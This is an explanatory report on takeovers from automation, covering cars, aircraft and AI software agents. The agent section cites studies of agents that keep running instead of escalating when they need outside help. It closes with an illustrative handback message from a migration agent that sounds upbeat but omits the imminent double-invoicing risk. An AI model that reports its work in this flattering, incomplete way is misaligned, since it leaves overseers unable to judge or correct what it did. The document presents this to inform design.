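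The rule matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed budget of 7 seconds did, with an average error 13% smaller. But drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might also have done better than 7. The researchers did not compare their rule with a fixed budget of that length, and none of the drivers experienced an adaptive budget.

The rule also requires a predicted takeover time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes a machine learning model trained on the data from Zhang's meta-analysis, with 18 variables such as age, task, urgency and type of signal. Each of its 519 training examples is the average for a group of people in one condition, so the model can estimate how long similar people usually take in a similar situation, but not how long a particular driver will take on a particular occasion. In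 the illustrative example, a perfect prediction of the average, 2.8 seconds, would give a budget of about 9.2 seconds under Liang's rule, and 3 to 4% of drivers would still be too late.

Finally, a car can't give the driver more time than it has. If it detects a crash 194 metres ahead, with 7 seconds left, it can't give the driver 10 seconds unless it slows down, even if it predicts that the driver needs them. Liang and her co-authors acknowledge that adaptive budgets are mainly useful for limits that the car detects well in advance, such as roadworks on a map.

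### Can gaze or brain activity set the budget?

In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) wanted cars to adapt their takeover requests to the driver's gaze and mental workload. They ran two simulator experiments to find out what such a system should do, but did not build or test one.

In one experiment, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to press a button on the steering wheel before the car stopped driving itself. There was no hazard. On average they pressed it with 1.3, 4.6 and 8.3 seconds left, so they took about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds. A longer time limit almost inevitably leaves more time, since even drivers who always responded in exactly 3 seconds would have more left. The limit therefore had a very large effect on the time left, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation associated with a factor after setting the others aside) of 0.93. It is more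 informative that people felt more time pressure with 4 seconds than with 12.

The drivers wore an EEG headset, which measures electrical activity in the brain. Its workload estimate did not change significantly with the budget (partial eta squared 0.03) or the complexity of the surroundings (0.06). Gomaa and colleagues concluded that the method was not mature enough for driving, because movement disturbs the signal.

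Gaze looked like a more promising measure. After people took over driving, the complexity of the surroundings had a large effect (0.37) on how often they looked at traffic signs. However, the paper's results section reports more looks in simple surroundings, but its discussion section reports more in complex ones. The time budget had no significant effect on any gaze measure.

The researchers recommend a time budget of 12 seconds in complex surroundings and 8 in simple ones. This is sensible given what other studies found about traffic, but their own experiment gives it little support because they found no significant sign that a longer budget helped more in complex surroundings. Until someone tests an adaptive budget against a generous fixed one, designers have better grounds for choosing the fixed budget.

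### Sound, vibration or light

Drivers respond faster to sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone, according to Zhang's meta-analysis. An experiment by Yoon and colleagues, which Liang's review reports in detail, indicates how much faster. The figures here average the results for drivers who had been on the phone and those who had been watching a video.

| Signal | Average takeover time |
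|---|---|
| Visual only | 2.5 s |
| Sound only or vibration only | 2.3 s |
| Any two of the three | 2.0 to 2.1 s |
| All three | 2.1 s |

A car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres in half a second. In the illustrative example, reducing the median by that much, from 2.5 to 2.0 seconds, cuts the share of drivers who are too late with a 7-second budget from 17% to 8%. Extending the budget to 10 seconds would help more, if the sensors allow it.

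The third signal did not make drivers faster, but it may still be worth having, because a driver can miss a tone while wearing headphones or a vibration through a thick coat. An earlier review of 22 studies by Vogelpohl and colleagues concluded that signals to several senses also improved the manoeuvre itself, though Zhang and colleagues note that its results were sometimes inconsistent.

Gomaa's other experiment shows that people are more likely to miss a visual signal if it is in the wrong place. Twenty-nine people had to take over from a car when an icon appeared, 7 seconds before a collision, either on the windscreen (a head-up display) or on a tablet beside the steering wheel (a head-down display). They missed 3 requests on the windscreen and 15 on the tablet, which is about 3% and 13% if each display showed half of the 232 requests. When they responded, they took 2.6 seconds with the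 windscreen and 2.8 with the tablet. Counting each missed request as 7 seconds increases the difference to 0.6 seconds.

With the windscreen display, drivers also followed an ideal path more closely during the manoeuvre, with an average correlation of 0.66 compared with 0.46. The effects are modest, with a partial eta squared (calculated from the reported test statistics) of about 0.03 for response time and 0.08 for the path. A tone would probably have prevented many of the misses, so the icon's position may matter less in a car that also makes a sound.

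The researchers suggest the head-down display for critical situations, where a fast response matters most, even though drivers responded more slowly with it on average. Drivers were slightly faster with it in complex surroundings, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also divided drivers into two groups by gaze, one of which missed 14 of the 18 requests. They describe that group as watching the road less in one part of the paper and more in another, so a designer can't derive a rule from this grouping.

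More urgent signals don't always make drivers respond faster. Gomaa and colleagues cite an experiment by Sadeghian Borojeni and colleagues in which drivers responded quickly to urgent signals on straight roads. On curves, they responded more slowly to urgent signals than to non-urgent ones, perhaps because they needed to work out how to steer before touching the wheel. A car could use a less urgent signal on a curve, or signal before the curve begins.

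### One warning or two

A staged warning lets the driver get ready before having to act. The car first signals that the driver will soon have to take over, and the driver can look at the road without touching anything. The car gives a later signal when it is time to take over.

In a 2025 study that Liang's group describes, an interval of 7 seconds between the early warning and the action signal gave drivers enough time to understand the situation, and they performed well and were satisfied. With 9 seconds, they started paying more attention to their other task again. The early warning is therefore most useful if the action signal follows before the driver turns back to the other task.

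For roadworks already in the car's data, a designer might try a preparatory message 15 seconds ahead and the takeover request at 8 seconds. At 100 km/h, these points are 417 and 222 metres from the roadworks. The main benefit should be that the driver manoeuvres better, having already seen the traffic when the request comes. The driver may also respond faster to the request, but a study that timed only this response would miss most of the benefit. When the car detects a problem with only 7 seconds left, it should skip the preparatory message.

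### What the message should say

A request can be just "take over", or it can add the reason ("lane closed ahead") or a direction ("move left"). The experiments described here varied the timing, position and type of signal but not the wording, so the support for each version is mainly argument.

Giving the reason for a takeover request should help most when the driver cannot see that reason. A driver who looks up and sees a crash learns little from the word "crash". But if a sensor has failed, the road looks normal, and a driver who hears only "take over" may search for a hazard that isn't there or decide that the request was a false alarm. Knowing the reason can also change what the driver does. A driver will stay in the lane if told that its markings are missing, but will look for a gap in traffic if told that the lane is closed.

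However, a spoken sentence such as "Take over, the right lane is closed ahead" lasts about three seconds, during which the car travels 83 metres. If the driver has 7 seconds available, waiting for the sentence to end uses almost half of them. It makes sense to begin with a tone that always means "take over" and let the spoken explanation follow while the driver is already watching the road. With a staged warning, the preparatory message can include the reason, because there is time to listen then.

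Telling the driver what to do is riskier than describing the hazard. "Move left" might save a driver the time it takes to choose, but it could send them into a motorcycle that the car's sensors have missed. The car would need to keep checking the left lane until the driver moves, and if it can do that reliably, it may be able to change lanes by itself. "Right lane closed" gives the driver most of the same help and leaves them to check the mirror. A comparison of the two messages should measure which lane drivers choose and whether they look first, as well as how quickly they turn the wheel.

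## Transferring control, and what happens if nobody takes it

A driver who has looked up and taken hold of the wheel does not control the steering until the automation releases it. If the automation is making a large correction at that moment, the release can disturb the car's motion. Similarly, on the flight with the fuel leak, the aircraft tended to roll after the crew disconnected the autopilot.

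### How a release causes a bump

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h in a steady side wind that would accelerate it sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared. The automation steers slightly into the wind to keep the car straight, so a driver looking up from a film sees nothing unusual. When the driver takes the wheel, the automation drops its whole correction at once, and nothing opposes the wind until the driver works out how much to steer.

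If the push $a$ stays constant and the car does not turn, the drift after $t$ seconds without steering is

$$y_{\text{sudden}} = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2, \qquad y_{\text{gradual}} = \frac{at^3}{6T}$$

The gradual version assumes that the automation removes its correction evenly over $T$ seconds, here four.

| Time before the driver corrects | Sudden release | Gradual release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.25 m off course, drifting at 0.5 m/s | 0.02 m off course, drifting at 0.06 m/s |
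| 2 s | 1.0 m off course, drifting at 1.0 m/s | 0.17 m off course, drifting at 0.25 m/s |

A car 1.8 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, so it crosses the line if the driver hesitates for two seconds after a sudden release. After a gradual release, the wheel pulls only a little at first, and the driver can match the pull as it grows. But a driver who does nothing still drifts 1.3 metres over the four seconds, so the automation should stop reducing its correction if the driver isn't steering.

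Four seconds may also be too short. *Highly Automated Driving* (van Dintel, 2019), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, cites one experiment in which drivers needed 6 to 9 seconds to steady their position in the lane after a takeover request, and another in which they took up to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering. It also cites evidence that drivers need time to adapt if the car's speed has changed since they last steered. A driver who last steered at 50 km/h and takes over at 130 km/h can easily turn the wheel too far.

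Another kind of bump happens when the person's control is in the wrong position. Some airliner autopilots, such as the 747's, move the pilots' wheel, so it is already in the right position when a pilot takes it. A joystick may instead stay centred while the automation commands 10° of left turn. If control then switches to the joystick, the command jumps from 10° to zero. Designers can prevent this by moving the joystick to 10° before the transfer, or by adding 10° to the joystick's command at first and gradually removing it. Engineers in process plants call this *bumpless transfer*. The manual setting continuously follows the controller's output, so the valve doesn't move when an operator switches to manual.

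The person taking over needs to match the force on the control as well as its position. A steering wheel turned into the wind springs back towards the centre when the motor disengages, unless the driver's grip is already supplying the force that held it there.

### Confirming who has control

Pilots usually hand over control aloud: one says "you have control", and the other takes the controls and answers "I have control". A designer can build the same exchange into a car. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on lane keeping systems, requires protection against switching the system off by accident, for example by making the driver press a button twice. The car must also confirm that the driver has control of the steering when the system is switched off, for instance by checking for hands on the wheel.

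The car must then indicate that the system is off, but the visual signal can be the disappearance of the symbol that showed it was on. People easily miss a symbol disappearing, so a message such as "You are driving" is safer. The regulation also forbids the car to switch automatically from full automation to a lesser function that still steers or controls the speed, so the driver does not have to work out which tasks they have taken over. Emergency braking stays on, but steering support may continue only to ease the driver back in, and it must fade.

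Drivers can also take over by accident. In van Dintel's simulator, one version of the automation switched off when the driver put more than 2 newton-metres of torque on the wheel. A knee could do that, since it is roughly the torque from a litre of water hanging from the side of the rim. The regulation therefore requires an override to exceed a threshold of both force and duration, and to come from a driver who is holding the wheel. The car may also reduce or block an input that is about to cause a collision.

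A partial takeover is harder to notice. Under the regulation, what the driver gets depends on what they touch:

| Driver's action | Speed | Steering | What else happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the car, hands off the wheel | Driver brakes | Automated | A takeover request begins |
| Brakes harder than the car, holding the wheel | Driver | Driver | The system switches off |
| Steers past the threshold, holding the wheel | Driver | Driver | The system switches off |
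| Switches on the indicator | Automated | Automated | A takeover request begins |

So pressing the brake can give the driver control of the speed alone or of the steering too, depending on where their hands are. This makes sense because a car should not release the steering when nobody is holding the wheel. But a driver who brakes with one hand resting on the wheel may not realise that they are now steering as well. Tests of the design should include this case.

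### Sharing the wheel

These are all problems of traded control, in which control must pass from one party to the other. In *shared control*, both parties work on the same task together. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces the distinction to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study, which also produced the levels of automation. The paper uses "shared control" only for tasks that either party could also perform alone. A car that only warns the driver is not sharing control, because the driver still does all the steering.

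In *haptic shared control*, a motor and the driver's hands turn the same steering wheel, and the driver feels what the motor is doing. The two torques add up:

$$T_{\text{driver}} + T_{\text{motor}} = J\ddot\theta + B\dot\theta + K\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of the wheel, $J$ its inertia, $B$ the damping and $K$ the stiffness that pulls it back to the centre. When the wheel is still, only the last term remains. If $K$ is 0.5 newton-metres per degree (an invented value), holding the wheel at 6° takes 3 newton-metres. If the motor supplies 2, the driver supplies 1. If the motor pushes the other way with 2, the driver needs 5 and can feel that the car is following a different path.

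Designers can adjust how strongly the motor pushes. At full strength the car drives itself, and at zero the driver does everything. They can therefore transfer control to the driver gradually by turning the strength down.

Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed the horse and rider as a model for transferring control in 2003. A horse can follow a path and avoid obstacles without instructions, and the rider feels through the reins and saddle what it is about to do. The rider can loosen the reins to leave most of the work to the horse, or tighten them to direct it closely. A rider who feels the horse hesitate can tighten the reins before anything goes wrong. Norman popularized the idea in a 2007 book but noted that riding smoothly takes considerable skill. De Winter objects that the comparison does not explain how to build a car that works this way, and that riding is dangerous.

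### The Delft experiment

Van Dintel tested whether haptic shared control could make takeovers smoother. Thirty drivers played Angry Birds on a touchscreen in a moving simulator while the car drove itself at 100 km/h. A stationary vehicle then appeared ahead, and the car requested a takeover either 5 or 7 seconds before reaching it. Each driver did ten takeovers in which the car released the steering immediately and ten in which the steering motor kept helping, including with the lane change.

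With shared control, drivers held a steadier path, accelerated sideways less and got clear of the vehicle's path earlier. They took about as long to respond as they did without it, which makes sense because the two versions differed only after the driver intervened. However, they left a smaller gap when passing the stationary vehicle.

The timing probably explains the smaller gap. The motor guided every lane change along a path lasting 4 seconds. With 5 seconds' notice, drivers responded after about 2 seconds on average, which left 3 seconds, so they were passing the obstacle before the guided lane change had finished. Drivers who wanted to swerve more sharply had to push against the motor, and the conflicting forces were significantly larger with 5 seconds' notice than with 7. This resistance to sharp turns is a serious drawback in the most urgent takeovers. Van Dintel recommends guidance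 that adapts its path to the urgency and to the driver's first movements.

The steadier path is weaker evidence than it sounds. The measure appears to compare each takeover with the same driver's average path, and guidance that always follows the same curve would make the takeovers more alike anyway. The measurement also stops when the car passes the obstacle, so it doesn't show whether drivers settled into the new lane more smoothly. In an earlier study, Kondo, Wada and Sonoda found that shared control kept drivers steadier than switching the automation off at the moment of the request. They found no significant advantage over automation that stayed on until the driver intervened, which is the comparison a designer needs.

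Drivers hit the stationary vehicle in 5 of the 600 takeovers, four times with immediate release and once with shared control. They responded too late each time, so the type of release probably made little difference. Van Dintel replaced the data from each collision with that driver's average from other takeovers. An error delayed the takeover request by two seconds in 45 takeovers with immediate release. The stationary vehicle was already in view during the delay, but the drivers did not notice it until the request sounded.

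### Should drivers share control or trade it?

De Winter and colleagues wrote their paper after ten years of debating the question in front of students. Abbink argues for haptic shared control, de Winter argues for traded control, and Petermeijer looks for a resolution. Abbink and Petermeijer also supervised van Dintel's thesis.

Abbink argues that as long as the driver is responsible for catching the automation's mistakes, the driver should feel them developing through the wheel. He relies on a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who were sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had left the steering to the automation ran off it. Abbink accepts that traded control works in aviation, where crews have more training and usually more time than drivers.

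De Winter replies that a silent failure just before a bend is rare and about the worst case anyone could choose. He finds little benefit from shared control in ordinary driving. In one simulator study on a narrow road, drivers were on average 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with shared control and 8.7 without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which could easily cancel such a small gain. When the motor steers the same way as the driver, the forces may be too weak to feel, so the driver can lose track of whether the system is on. Drivers find the force unpleasant when it opposes them and may switch the system off.

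His boldest argument concerns emergency steering. Using results from a simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, he assumes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into danger in the other 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, he expects 10 collisions with the automation in sole control, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance, because many drivers steer wrongly or too little. But the calculation includes only real emergencies, and automation with sole control might also swerve when nothing is wrong. In this study it disconnected the steering wheel, so the driver could not have resisted. The argument supports excluding the driver during the last second before a crash, but it has little bearing on how to hand control back.

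Petermeijer suggests trading control on simple roads, where the car can warn the driver well in advance and bring itself to safety, and sharing control where the limits of the automation are harder to define. He notes that there is little evidence that keeping hands on the wheel keeps drivers attentive. He also describes a test-track comparison in which the car drove uncomfortably close to a parked car. With traded control, steering away switched the automation off, while with shared control drivers could correct the car's path and keep the automation running. Drivers preferred shared control, though they felt the automation push back.

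The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Abbink accepts traded control once the manufacturer takes responsibility for the driving. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about level 2, where the driver supervises. Sharing control has a clear advantage there, since a driver who wants 30 centimetres more room from a parked car should not have to take over the whole task to get it. A level 3 driver watching a film is not holding the wheel, so shared control can only smooth the seconds after they take hold of it. The Delft experiment suggests that shared control should then give way quickly if the driver steers hard.

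### Choosing a fallback

If the driver never takes the wheel, the system needs a *fallback*, a way to reduce the risk without a person. There are five basic choices, and a system can combine them.

| Fallback | Where it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and continue | Fog or worn lane markings, if the system still works at a lower speed | Faster traffic comes up behind, and the limit may still arrive |
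| Stop in the lane | A slow queue, or a failure that rules out changing lanes | Another vehicle hits the stopped car |
| Reach a safer place | A hard shoulder or lay-by within reach | The system has to change lanes while something is wrong with it |
| Hold position | A hovering drone or a ship | The battery runs down, or the fault is in the position sensor |
| Keep limited function | An aircraft or a chemical plant | People assume that everything still works |

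A fallback can use only what still works after the failure. A car that has lost its rear sensors cannot safely change lanes, so it may have to stop where it is. If the main power supply fails, even stopping requires a second supply for the brakes and steering. Designers should therefore list what still works after each failure and pick the best fallback that relies only on that. They also have to decide what happens if the person responds partway through the fallback, when the car may be braking or between lanes.

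### Regulation No. 157 step by step

The United Nations regulation covers most of these decisions for automated lane keeping. The times below count from the start of the takeover request, and the last three rows apply only if the driver has not taken over.

| Time | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, stops the film and keeps driving, perhaps more slowly |
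| By 4 s | Strengthens the warning, which must now include vibration if the car is moving |
| From 10 s | Begins the *minimum risk manoeuvre*: switches on the hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
| From about 13 s | Changes lanes to reach a safer stopping place, if it is able to and this reduces the risk |
| Standstill | Switches the system off, leaves the hazard lights on and stays put until someone drives it away |

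The car can skip the ten-second wait in a severe failure, and it can change lanes sooner if, for example, the hard shoulder is about to end. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the driver cannot use the system again until they next start the car.

The driver can take over at any point before the car stops. As at other times, they can do so by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. During a request or a minimum risk manoeuvre, they can also do it more easily, by taking hold of the wheel while looking at the road or the mirrors. This suits a driver who is responding to a request and doesn't yet need to steer.

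The original regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The current version allows 130, but a car that goes faster than 60 must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. At the normal braking limit, a car doing 130 km/h stops in 9 seconds and 163 metres. The usual three-second wait leaves 6 seconds for lane changes, and a car in the fast lane of a three-lane motorway needs three of them to reach the hard shoulder, so it may stop before it gets there. If it brakes half as hard, it takes 18 seconds and 326 metres to stop. The regulation permits this because it sets only an upper limit on braking. A designer who wants the car to reach the shoulder should therefore make it brake gently.

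These timings are still current. The version with the higher speed limit took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' amendment-tracking page, *UN R157* (2022), lists four supplements to it, the latest adopted in June 2025. Their summaries cover topics such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and where cars may change lanes, and mention no change to the takeover. Carmakers do not always use the whole permitted range. The Mercedes-Benz system that de Winter and colleagues described in 2022 ran only on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h, with ten seconds' notice of a takeover.

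Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 185, which covers fully driverless systems, on 24 June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), it relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on monitoring in service and on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the system is safe. Regulation No. 157 entered into force seven months after its adoption, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* (2020). On the same schedule, Regulation No. 185 would apply from January 2027.

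A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems from the older regulation if they already have approval under the new one. Manufacturers who use the exemption may have to justify the timings and fallback they choose, whereas today they can cite the ten seconds in the rules.

### When stopping is dangerous or impossible

A stationary car can still be in danger, although the name "minimum risk manoeuvre" can suggest otherwise. Suppose the car has stopped in its lane just beyond a bend, and a driver coming round the bend at 130 km/h sees it from 100 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the driver needs about 163 metres to stop and will hit the car at almost 100 km/h. Driving on slowly to a straight stretch or a lay-by would have been safer, provided that the car's sensors and steering still worked. Stopping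 is also a bad choice on a level crossing or in a tunnel filling with smoke. The regulation allows for such judgements because it requires the stopping place that reduces the risk most "under the given circumstances".

An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, because its wings need moving air to hold it up, so its fallback has to be a form of flight it can keep up for a while, such as wings level at a steady height and speed. On Air France 447, holding a known pitch and thrust for about a minute would have been enough. An autopilot that is running out of capacity for maneuver might keep its remaining correction in place, give up a climb or a turn, and warn the crew. A simpler autopilot would disconnect and leave them with an aircraft that is already rolling.

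This gains time, but the aircraft has to land before the fuel runs out. Some light aircraft now have an emergency system that can choose an airport, fly there and land if the pilot is unable to. That is a complete fallback, but the automation must be able to do the most difficult part of the flight by itself. In aircraft without such a system, the crew are the fallback, so the automation has to alert them while it can still hold the aircraft steady.

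## Taking over from AI software agents

Unlike a car or an aircraft, an AI agent that works in a browser or on a company's code can usually stop within seconds without causing an accident. The agent's language model chooses an action, such as clicking a button or running a command, receives the result, and then chooses the next action, until it finishes or stops. This can take hours, and the person who requested the work is often busy with something else.

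The harder problem is finding out what state the agent has left things in. A driver who looks up from a film can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but someone who takes over from a software agent may face a log of 300 actions, a half-rewritten file, a sent email that can't be recalled and a program the agent started that is still running. They depend on the agent's own account of its work much more than a driver depends on the dashboard.

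### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months in the company's own research organisation, more than half of the successful coding tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how the tasks had turned out.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reported that these tasks "still required" an intervention. OpenAI does write that agents need a lot of steering on complex tasks, but the count itself shows only that people stepped in. Some of them may have corrected a mistake that the agent would have found anyway. The count also leaves out failed tasks, where people may have stepped in too late or not at all.

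Designers of tools for long tasks should therefore treat takeovers as routine and expect the person taking over to be distracted. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and more of its researchers were running at least four agents at once.

Most agent work is much shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. The median stretch of work before the agent stopped was about 45 seconds, and about one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Users who had completed around ten sessions interrupted 5% of these stretches, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The experienced users also let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

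Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people who keep using a tool may always have differed from those who give up on it. A user who approves every action also has less reason to interrupt.

Users most often interrupted the agent to give it information it lacked. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, some of which the agent could have asked for. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% because the user had changed the requirements.

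### When the agent should stop

An agent should stop and hand the task back to a person if it lacks the authority to continue, the next step cannot be undone, its instructions conflict, or repeated attempts have failed. Agents often don't follow these rules, even though the rules are easy to write.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to missing authority and repeated failure. They introduced faults into 102 software repair tasks that agents could otherwise solve. Some faults needed outside help, such as a folder that only an administrator could unlock, while others cleared if the agent tried again. Eight models made 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. In 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent collected enough evidence to show this, typically within the first ten steps. Yet a third of the runs that needed help continued until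 they had used up all their steps.

The researchers then gave the agents a tool for escalating to a person and told them that not finishing was acceptable. The share of runs that used up their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. A few agents now gave up on faults that would have cleared, but this is a small drawback, and the change is simple.

One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, hardly ever used the tool. For this model, the researchers added a separate program that watched for the telltale pattern of errors and prompted the agent to review the remaining work. The agent's success rate after the fault was fixed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Designers can therefore put part of the stopping rule outside the model, for example by pausing the agent after three different attempts fail for the same reason.

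Agents find it harder to notice that their instructions are incomplete or contradictory. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, prepared 300 tasks in which an average of 3.8 necessary pieces of information per task were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, another language model with access to the answers. The table shows how often each model completed a task in at least one of three attempts.

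| Model | Database queries, full information | Database queries, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The test is severe because an agent needs every missing piece to succeed. Even an agent that noticed each gap 80% of the time would notice all of them in only about 43% of tasks, if the gaps were independent. The models in the table asked about only 14% to 61% of the gaps, depending on the model and the type of task. Newer models may do better, and the researchers trained a smaller model to ask better questions.

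An agent cannot ask all its questions at the start, because many arise only once the work is under way. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A person who answers a few questions at the start and then leaves may still be needed later.

A little help at the right moment may greatly improve an agent's results. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a Microsoft research prototype of the same name could ask for help from a simulated user with extra information about each task. The share of tasks the agent completed rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Some of this gain came from the simulated user supplying the final answer, which happened in 18% of tasks.

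### Why approving every action does not work

If an agent has to ask before every action, as a cautious designer might require, people are likely to stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that people miss dangerous actions, because most of the actions were probably safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, testers were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

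The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the result while announcing a feature that replaces most of these prompts, though the independent developer Simon Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real. Fatigue may explain the decline during a session, but it cannot explain everything, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may never have read the prompts, and others may not have understood the command.

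Users responded very differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, so the comparison isn't a fair test of attention. Still, it suggests that people use a chance to object when the question is worth their time.

It therefore makes sense for agents to ask rarely and about things that matter. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public developer interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asks only before irreversible actions would ask roughly four times in 500 actions.

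Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent can scroll a page freely but needs approval to upload a file. Clicking a button could do almost anything, so a language model judges each case. Mozannar and colleagues watched twelve people use the system. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted to approve payments. Some also wanted the option to correct an action instead of just approving or blocking it.

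### How a person interrupts

In Magentic-UI, the user and the agent first agree on a plan, which the user can edit. The user can then pause the agent at any time or start clicking in its browser, and the system immediately hands over control of the browser. It shows a message that the user is in control and should tell the agent about any changes they make.

An agent's information can go out of date while a person is in control, just as a driver's does while the car drives itself. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, had a takeover mode for entering passwords and payment details. OpenAI said it did not record what the user typed in this mode. This protects privacy, but it also means the agent has to check the page again before it continues.

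Stopping an agent immediately is right when it is using a browser but can be wrong when it is changing a database. If the agent is halfway through writing a thousand records, stopping at once may leave the database with only 500 of them. Programmers can avoid this with a *transaction*, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Where transactions are impossible, the interface could offer both "stop now" and "stop after this batch". It should also list any programs the agent has started, because pausing the agent does not necessarily stop them.

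People differ in how often they step in and what they do afterwards. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent. One group almost never stepped in. Another did so rarely and late, then usually finished the task themselves. A third made short corrections early and gave control back, and the fourth stepped in often and took turns with the agent. A design that works only if the user gives control back would not suit some of these people well.

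The same researchers trained models to predict when users would step in, so that the agent could ask at those moments. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, but so was a rule that always predicted no intervention. Unlike the rule, the model identified some of the interventions. Sixteen people rated an agent with such predictions 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the earlier version. Only four of them had used both versions, so this is weak evidence that the predictions helped.

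After an interruption, the agent has to combine the new information with the work it has already done. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks. By default, they sent a further message about 60% of the way through a task. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks and Mistral-Large-3 about 23%. Most successes came within ten actions of the message.

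Zou and colleagues compared these runs with runs that never received the message, so the results do not show how well the agents would have done with the full request from the start. The agents' earlier progress also remained valid after the messages. If a person interrupts because the agent has just changed the wrong records, the agent must also repair the damage, which is probably harder.

### A data migration that stops halfway

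Suppose a company asks an agent to move 80,000 customer accounts from an old billing system to a new one overnight. The agent starts at 22:00 and copies the accounts in batches of 1,000. It should finish by 05:00 and then switch off invoicing in the old system. At 01:40, its permission to write to the new system expires, partway through batch 43. It leaves this message:

> Great progress on the migration! Most of the accounts have moved over successfully. I ran into a permissions issue and need your help to finish. How would you like to proceed?

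Everything in the message is true, but the reader will probably renew the permission and go back to bed, because they have no way of knowing that both systems will send invoices at 06:00. A usable handback would include the following.

| Part | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|
| Urgent request | Pause the new system's invoices before 06:00, or at least 42,600 customers will receive two |
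| Goal | Move all 80,000 accounts by 05:00, then switch off invoicing in the old system |
| Reason for stopping | Permission to write to the new system expired at 01:40; two attempts to reconnect failed, and only an administrator can renew it |
| Steps done | 42,000 accounts copied and checked; another 600 copied but not checked |
| Pending effects | Both systems will send invoices at 06:00 |
| Assumption | 1,150 accounts had no country, so the agent entered the UK, which affects their tax |
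| Uncertainty | Another 100 accounts may have arrived just before the connection failed; copying them again without checking could create duplicates |
| How to undo | Delete the accounts labelled "night move" from the new system; the old accounts are unchanged. After 06:00, this would also delete records of invoices |

The urgent request comes first because the person taking over has limited time, even though the copying has stopped. The agent copied 42,600 accounts in 220 minutes, so the remaining 37,400 would take about 193 minutes. If someone renews the permission after about 02:45, the agent can't finish before the invoices go out, and pausing the invoices is the only good option. The agent should therefore telephone somebody rather than leave a message in a chat window.

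The company also needs a fallback in case nobody answers. The agent cannot pause the new system's invoices, because it has lost access to that system. The designers could have avoided the problem by keeping invoicing turned off in the new system until the migration was complete. They could also have made each batch a transaction, so that no batch would be left half-copied.

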